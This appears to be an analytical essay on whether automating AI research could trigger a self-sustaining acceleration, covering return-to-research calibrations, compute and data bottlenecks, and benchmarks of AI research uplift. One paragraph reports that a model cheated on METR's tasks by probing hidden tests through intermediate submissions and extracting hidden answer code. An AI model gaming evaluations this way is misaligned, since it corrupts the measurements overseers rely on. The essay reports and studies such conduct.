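The return to research is essentially r again. In Jones's equation the elasticity of progress to research effort is λ, and its elasticity to existing software quality is 1 − β, so the fraction in square brackets becomes λ/β. (Cunningham and colleagues count experimental compute as part of research effort, whereas r usually refers to labour alone.)

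The product of the other two elasticities, here called the feedback into research, is the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Chan and colleagues assume that research labour grows in proportion to A, which sets this feedback to 1 and reduces the condition to r > 1. While people still do much of the work, the feedback may be weaker, in which case r must be higher to meet the condition.

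### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, according to a 2024 estimate. Laboratory staff and experimental compute have grown at the same rate, so the ratio of output growth to input growth is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. Across past models, the index rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, or 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm. They assume that better algorithms raise capability just as extra compute does. If capability is the exponential of the index, so that each point is an equal proportional gain, the elasticity is 6.5. The choice of scale does not affect the result, because a different scale would change the other elasticity to compensate.

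They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining factor, the response of research effort to capability, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.154 = 1, each additional index point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

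Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift, which is very likely too high. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that uplift comes to ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent.

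A year of progress triples algorithmic efficiency, which adds about 7 points to the index. At 9 per cent per point, that multiplies research effort by about 1.9. But with a return to research of 1, a laboratory needs three times the effort to triple efficiency again the following year. Laboratories now make up the shortfall by hiring people and buying chips. Without these additions, progress would slow down.

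Even 9 per cent is a high estimate, because the engineers reported a gain in their own work, and research also needs computing power. If human labour accounts for a third of research spending, as one estimate of the cost of developing models suggests, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by only about 3 per cent per point. The uplift and the score also come from different models, since the engineers gave their figure in a survey for Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

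### How easily the verdict changes

Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list 2.5-fold a year for the main training run at the largest scale, threefold for the main training run in general, and two estimates for all software, 3.5-fold and tenfold. The table shows the condition recalculated for each estimate, with the growth of research inputs kept at threefold. The last two columns give the left-hand side of the condition, which must exceed 1.

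| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point | Result with a fourfold uplift | Result with a twofold uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

With tenfold growth, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The estimated 9 per cent exceeds it, so the result changes to a self-sustaining acceleration. The estimate equals the threshold at about sevenfold growth. A twofold uplift gives only about 4 per cent per point, which is below the threshold in every row. With the original threefold growth, the uplift would have to reach nearly twelvefold to meet the condition.

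Faster algorithmic progress raises the result above the threshold only if research inputs didn't also grow faster, and they may have. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because they don't know how much of total research spending goes to running those models. If inputs grew fivefold a year while efficiency grew tenfold, the result with a fourfold uplift would be 0.81, below the threshold again.

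The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, whereas the condition depends on the value of the next point. Cunningham and colleagues think each point has recently been worth more than the one before. Suppose the uplift was twofold after the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average would still be 9 per cent, but the last 4 points would each be worth 17 per cent, enough to pass the original threshold.

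An alternative calculation multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a number, γ (gamma), that measures how far a more capable model can stand in for more copies of an old one. This avoids asking engineers how much faster they work. Existing studies imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so one index point is equivalent to very roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies. With γ at 0.3, the laboratory would pass the 15 per cent threshold once AI researchers took up just over half of its research spending. With γ at 0.15, it would fall slightly short even if they took up all of it. Only the laboratories could supply the spending share, and the values of γ come from combining older studies of different tasks and models.

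Anyone who repeats the calibration should also take the 6.5 and the 16 points from the same edition of the index, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists a report of 4 November 2026 on rebuilding the index with a Bayesian model.

In their note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration. Their caution is justified because the verdict depends on which of two published growth rates is used, so it is weak evidence that the loop is safely below the threshold.

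### Why r can exceed 1 without a self-sustaining acceleration

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r above 1 and write that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold. These claims are consistent because r assumes a feedback into research of 1, and the present feedback appears to be weaker. Multiplying 0.087 (the unrounded 9 per cent) by 6.5 gives 0.56, so a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only 0.56 per cent. With an r of 1.5, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.84. Because this is below 1, progress would slow down now if outside inputs stopped growing, but it would accelerate after full automation.

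For the present loop to sustain itself, r would have to exceed about 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, is just above that, and their estimate for computer vision is well below it. The comparison is rough because they measured research input by counting papers, but it shows that the disputes about r and uplift need to be settled together.

Full automation might produce a feedback above 1. If AI researchers were the only input to research, the range for γ would imply a feedback between about 1 and 2. The assumption that research labour grows in proportion to A would then be at the cautious end of that range.

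Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over research tasks at the recent rate without ever taking over all of them. In his model, it would do so only if AI improved fast enough in both capability and efficiency, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of the other. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If it doesn't grow fast enough, the tasks left to people will limit overall progress. Efficiency is the work AI gets from each unit of inference compute. If it doesn't grow fast enough, the laboratory will spread the same number of automated researchers over more and more tasks.

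For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, above the required 1. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, because he estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and his model leaves out shortages of experimental and training compute. Like the sensitivity test above, his result depends heavily on the rate of efficiency growth. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those with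 the fastest fifth.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also finds a threshold at 1, for the ratio of the extra research productivity that an improvement feeds back to the rate at which research gets harder. In the paper's simplest model, extra spending speeds up progress without changing this ratio, and a self-improvement loop above the threshold can start so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress.

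According to Burtsev, measuring laboratories one at a time can miss an acceleration that they sustain together. Suppose two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined ratio is 1.1.

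### Narrow and broad capabilities

The analysis so far has treated capability as a single quantity, but the skills that speed up AI research may not be the ones that matter most outside it. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which affect economic output. Only narrow capabilities enter the feedback loop, so a laboratory's AI systems could find better training methods at an accelerating pace while their ability to do most other jobs improves no faster than before.

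Broad capabilities will accelerate as well only if better algorithms keep benefiting them. Suppose that algorithmic progress speeds up by 1.2 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency. Because 1.2 exceeds 1, algorithmic efficiency accelerates. Suppose also that each 1 per cent gain weakens the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues call the correction of −0.3 a superelasticity, because it is the elasticity of an elasticity. They guess that the superelasticity for capability as a whole is close to zero, since the index has risen steadily with the logarithm of computing power over a very wide range.

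A narrow acceleration seems plausible because AI learns fastest where it can check its own work. A program can measure within hours whether a change makes a small model train faster. Testing a business strategy or a medical treatment takes longer, and good data on whether they work may be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, with rapid gains in software, mathematics and games but slow progress in messier fields. The gap might not last, because AI systems working on benchmarks could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while in use. Either could help in many other fields.

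Forecasters can't tell from a single capability score which kind of acceleration is under way. They would need separate measures of how well AI does AI research and how well it does everything else. The kind of acceleration also affects the risk. Chan and colleagues note that society would have more time to respond if AI became superhuman in narrow fields long before it did so generally. But one of the narrow fields they name is hacking, where acceleration could do serious harm by itself.

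## How fast and how far an acceleration could go

An acceleration that meets the condition could build up over one year or ten, and it could stop after a small gain or a very large one. Chan and colleagues estimate the time course if AI does all the research and only diminishing returns hold it back. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The growth rate of software quality is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies that rate by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software alone doubles training efficiency.

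Progress runs ten times faster than at the start once A has doubled log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings, the time needed is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

The calculation requires the software to become about 370 times better in a year and a half. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 700-fold by 2026.

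Ho and Whitfill consider a λ as high as 1.40 unrealistic. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio r makes each doubling take 82 per cent as long as the last. Progress then takes 23 months to become ten times faster, only six months longer than before. But the software has to improve almost 4,000-fold in that time, so the acceleration is much more likely to run out of possible improvements first.

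The calculation also assumes that progress starts at today's pace, but full automation might raise it immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. AI systems used about half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so that compute would support about 20 million automated researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. Leading laboratories now employ thousands. If the new workforce only tripled the pace on the first day, progress would reach ten times today's pace in under five months.

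### Why the series has to break

With these numbers, the tenth doubling takes 12 days and the thirtieth takes little more than an hour. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 4.5 / 0.24, or about 19 months. A three-month training run that began in month 17 would not finish before the equation reached infinity.

No real process does this, so something that the equation omits must slow it down. Chan and colleagues left out shortages of computing power and data for simplicity. They add that some problems must be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are, and that hardware can only run so fast. An estimate of risk depends on how early such a limit takes hold. The pace little more than doubles if the limit stops the acceleration after three doublings, but rises elevenfold if it does so after nine.

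### Computing power for experiments

Researchers usually have to test a new training method on a model, which takes computing power. If a laboratory gains millions of automated researchers but no new chips, the researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments. More thought can replace some experiments by helping researchers choose better ideas and design better tests. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well one input can replace another. If computing power is fixed, adding researchers can raise research effort without limit when σ is above 1, but only up to a ceiling when σ is below 1.

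If computing power makes up two thirds of research spending, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, and σ is 0.5, unlimited labour would raise research effort by at most half. If σ is 0.9, it could raise research effort to about 38 times the starting level, which is still far below the 370-fold rise required in the 17-month calculation.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if σ is below 1, software alone can produce an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. They consider this fairly implausible because a constant staff of humans could then produce an explosion too. They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If computing power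 replaces labour easily, the companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee.

Measuring the research input as raw computing power gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that computing power would not be a bottleneck. The alternative model assumes that researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and it measures the input as the number of such experiments a laboratory could run. This gave a σ of −0.10. σ cannot meaningfully be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

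The answers differ because the largest models grew faster than computing power became cheaper, so an experiment near the frontier cost more each year relative to a researcher, even though a unit of computing power cost less. Better algorithms don't remove this bottleneck, because they make experiments and full training runs cheaper in the same proportion.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. A press report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their frontier estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The more optimistic estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a margin of error that includes 1, when they calculated the price of computing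 power differently.

Small experiments offer a way around the shortage of chips. If a test at a thousandth of full scale predicts the full-scale result, researchers can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. But that gain happens only once. To keep research effort growing on the same chips, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting full-scale results from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small scales already work, and they regard the question as open until there are more data.

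### Gains that appear only at large scale

The history of AI suggests that small tests can miss the most important discoveries. An earlier study had estimated that algorithmic progress made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They trained small models, with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and changed one component at a time. Together, all the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so some of them overlapped.

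Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they compared designs at different scales. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, the advantage of an early transformer grows to about 350-fold. In total, the researchers account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it comes from the transformer and from a better division of compute between model size and training data, both of which matter more as models grow.

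Measured software progress can continue without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a laboratory that keeps using one modern design and trains it with more compute every year. The design's efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would lose this kind of growth. If half the recent software gains were of this kind, the first doubling in the time course would take nine months, and reaching tenfold faster progress would take almost three years, even with the same λ and β. A new design as good as the transformer would still help, and a laboratory that already owned many chips would get the full benefit at once. But it would have to find the design first, and an innovation valuable at large scale might look unimpressive or even harmful in a small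 test.

The 350-fold figure is extrapolated from small models to training runs many thousands of times larger, and it is sensitive to small errors in the measured trend. The study also covers only the period up to 2023, before laboratories began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

### Data and the tasks left to people

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, laboratories have partly replaced this text by letting models attempt problems and learn from their successful attempts. This works wherever a computer can check the result quickly, which includes much of AI research. It works less well in biology, where checking a result may require a slow and expensive experiment. A data shortage might therefore do more to limit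 which skills accelerate than to slow the acceleration. Some researchers doubt there will be a shortage, because most past algorithmic progress seems to have let models learn more from the same amount of data.

Tasks that AI can't do set a different kind of limit. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) relates AI's effect on a research field to the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks from the other tasks. In the simplest case, people still have to do a tenth of the work on a project, measured by the time it used to take. Even if AI finishes the rest instantly, the project can go at most ten times faster. To make it a hundred times faster, AI would also have to do nine tenths of the work still left to people.

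So the bottleneck keeps returning unless automation continues fast enough, which is the capability condition in Tadepalli's model. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

### The time round the loop

Even with unlimited chips, data and automated labour, a laboratory must finish training a new model before that model can do research. In the 17-month time course, the third doubling takes 2.6 months, which is already shorter than a large training run.

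Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded that laboratories might get around this delay by continuing to improve an existing model after its main training run, or by making training more efficient. A laboratory that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

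Toby Ord examines the consequences of such delays in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. Jones's equation has no such delay, because every tiny improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord models separate rounds instead, and finds that capability can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time approaches zero.

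For example, suppose a loop always takes three months and squares capability each time, starting from 2. Capability reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in the first year, and about 10^77 by the end of the second. This growth is faster than any exponential, and the doubling time shrinks towards zero. But capability is finite at every date, because the loop has completed only a finite number of rounds by then.

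Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if it grows without bound and the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so capability doesn't become infinite by any fixed date. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Capability then becomes infinite even if it grows by only one unit per round.

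He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but a better main training run takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the process, so they would probably soon run out of improvements.

Ord therefore regards the default for a strong feedback loop as growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time. Such growth can also occur in a continuous model. For example, if each AI researcher's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, A, then A would follow dA/dt = A log A. It would grow as an exponential of an exponential but remain finite at all times.

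He expects that an actual acceleration might go through several phases. Progress would start at its human-driven exponential rate, speed up as automation shortened the generation time, and settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time could fall no further. It would finally level off as possible improvements ran out. A finite acceleration could still be dangerous. If AI research ran ten times faster and never accelerated again, each year would bring a decade of progress.

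### How much room software has left

Several kinds of limits could end the fast phase. Ord's examples include the limits of neural networks, the limits of silicon chips, and a lack of training data for skills that people have never written down. An acceleration might stall well below the limits of intelligence itself, and accelerations that began from different systems might stop at different levels.

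In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the probabilities of different outcomes. The simulation has three main uncertain inputs: how much full automation initially speeds up software progress, the returns to research effort, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They guessed that there was about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten, where a year of progress means the combined progress from software and computing power at recent rates. By comparison, the last twelve months of the 17-month time course contain nearly three years of progress in software alone.

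The distance to the limits is the weakest input. Davidson and Houlden asked various people for ways AI could become more efficient than the human brain and for guesses at the size of the gains, then had others review the answers. In an online comment, one of the two called these estimates especially speculative. He accepted that the real uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. Widening the range at the low end would also make early stalls more likely.

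### Adding chips and the wider economy

Once software approaches a ceiling, further acceleration depends on hardware. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from the research organisation Forethought, roughly estimates the probability that each feedback loop could sustain an acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that the slower hardware loops may be more dependable. An acceleration in software could then fade and a slower one in hardware take over.

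The loops can also strengthen one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where progress in one helps the others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when all the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so a software loop that is too weak by itself may still contribute to an explosion. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, with software research fully automated and 5 per cent of research automated in other sectors, growth reached infinity within six years. Tasks that resisted automation didn't prevent this as long as automation elsewhere advanced fast enough.

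Ord's argument also applies to the hardware loop, whose generation time is even further from zero than the software loop's because a chip factory takes years to build. The six years are better read as the time within which some limit outside the model must take hold than as a forecast of unlimited growth.

### Measured limits and assumed limits

The evidence for these limits ranges from company data to guesses in interviews.

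| Possible limit | What researchers have measured or projected | What they still have to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental compute | How four companies changed their mix of staff and computing power, with opposite results from Whitfill and Wu's two models | Whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models |
| Gains tied to scale | The advantage of newer designs in small models, by Gundlach and colleagues | That the trend holds at the frontier and after 2023 |
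| Data | The projected supply of internet text | How far learning from checked attempts works in fields without quick checks |
| Tasks left to people | Very little | Which tasks will remain, and how much they slow the rest |
| Training time | The present length of large runs, three months or more | The shortest generation time that still brings a real improvement |
| Room for better software | Past rates of improvement | Where the ceiling is |

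Better measurements of the present loop can't fill all of these gaps. Whether growth approaches a vertical asymptote depends on the whole future relation between capability and progress, including at capability levels that no system has reached. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens beyond that range. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but he would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments could require frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows.

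## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Nobody has directly measured how much each index point adds to research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of about 9 per cent, against a threshold of 15 per cent. Laboratories and outside researchers publish many other figures, from test scores to the share of code that AI writes. Estimating the speed of research from any of them takes further assumptions, although they look like more direct evidence.

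### A faster task and a faster laboratory

Suppose that coding takes up 40 per cent of the work on a research project and AI makes it four times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the project needs 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7 of its old time and goes 1.4 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only 1.7 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

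When only part of a process gets faster, the remaining parts limit how much the whole can speed up, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work, but people do more of the work that a tool makes easier. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of labour.

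"Uplift" is an ambiguous word for such gains. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes four things that it can mean:

- **Serial labour acceleration:** how many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are now.
- **Parallel labour acceleration:** how many times more staff the company would need, without AI, to be as productive as it is now.
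- **Current work acceleration:** how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- **Share of work:** the fraction of the work that AI does.

A tenfold serial acceleration would benefit a company much more than ten times the staff would, and more than having AI do 90 per cent of the work. Most published figures don't make clear which of the four quantities they measure.

### Research benchmarks

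A benchmark gives a model a fixed problem and scores the result. In one benchmark, which Anthropic runs on each model it releases, the model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a real-world gain, since the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

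Performance on other tests is uneven. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and largely leave out generating and choosing research ideas.

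Anthropic has tried to test that kind of judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a poor next step, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. This judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

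Researchers don't know in advance which of their decisions are wrong turns. If one in ten were a wrong turn, the model's suggestion would be better only 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 24 per cent of the time. A researcher who always followed it would usually do worse. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still evidence of improvement, but only at spotting mistakes that someone has already made.

### The time horizon

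METR's time horizon puts many different tasks on one scale. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, records how long they take, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each model it then fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50 per cent time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time later fell to roughly four months, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026.

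METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works alone, and that agents typically finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A laboratory also can't leave the model to do 12-hour jobs unchecked. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of only about an hour at 80 per cent reliability. He therefore guesses that it could automate less than half of a researcher's work, which would make the researcher less than twice as productive.

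METR can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails often enough on the longer tasks. If it solves nearly all of them, METR can tell that h is large but not how large. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Data were already sparse for shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 samples between one and four hours, the range that contained the horizons of the leading models of 2025. The topics of these samples were public, so a laboratory could have trained its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

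In June 2026, METR (2026) had another difficulty measuring the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

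*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. METR also asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

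Adding longer tasks extends the scale but doesn't make the tasks more like research in a laboratory. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times know as little about the background as a new employee would. On real work in autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, according to OpenAI figures reported by the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The task length at which the agents succeed half the time is therefore perhaps two or three hours, although the best models had passed 16 hours on METR's tasks months earlier.

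In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do inside companies, and that the gap is widening. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over and may hand over harder ones as models improve. But a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that a laboratory can delegate research tasks as long as the benchmark horizon.

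### The expenditure horizon

The time horizon also leaves out cost. METR (July 2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The agent's costs include computing for its experiments as well as running the model.

METR estimated the labour behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and asked a language model to estimate the effort behind each change. The resulting estimate was about 16 hours of labour, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent speed-up.

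METR then ran six AI models on the March 2026 version of the code, spending up to $10,000 on a single run. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 buys a 4 per cent speed-up. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions.

Anthropic's 52-fold result also came from making training code run faster, but the starting code was less optimized than NanoGPT. People had put an estimated 1,650 hours into NanoGPT over two years and had already found most of the easy gains. The same is probably true of the code a laboratory uses for its best models, so the small NanoGPT result is the better guide to how much agents can speed up that code by themselves.

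The expenditure horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the $14,400 is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the speedrun. Running an agent twice doesn't solve this, because agents seem able to find only certain kinds of improvement and a second run will mostly look for the same ones. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were good enough to adopt, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". He would have rejected others as brittle, such as one that stopped training the moment the model reached the target score.

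These results went out of date quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR hadn't tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers all three in 153 runs on a related contest for optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Fable 5 closed 82 per cent of the gap that the company used as its measure, compared with 39 per cent for Opus 4.8. That is a large improvement, but it can't be converted into METR's dollars because the contests differ.

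An expenditure horizon also covers only agents working alone, whereas most researchers use AI as an assistant. Once agents outperform people at every budget, the two cost curves no longer cross, so the horizon is undefined.

### Trials and surveys

A randomised trial can measure the effect of AI on people who use it. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The error in the developers' estimates is still relevant, because most later figures come from asking people how much AI helps them.

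When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks that they might have had to do without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so leaving them out makes the measured gain too small. In its July 2026 post, METR wrote that comparing researchers with and without AI would be very informative but is difficult to organise.

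Surveys are easier to run. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. According to Todd, researchers at Anthropic gave a median estimate of 2 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In March, the median answer from 130 members of Anthropic's research teams was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or what the question meant. Greenblatt's guess for serial labour acceleration at the time was about 1.55.

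By October, some Anthropic staff answering informal polls on the company's internal chat put their speedup from AI as high as 12 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which was then studying the company's internal data, called these polls very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a speedup for individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

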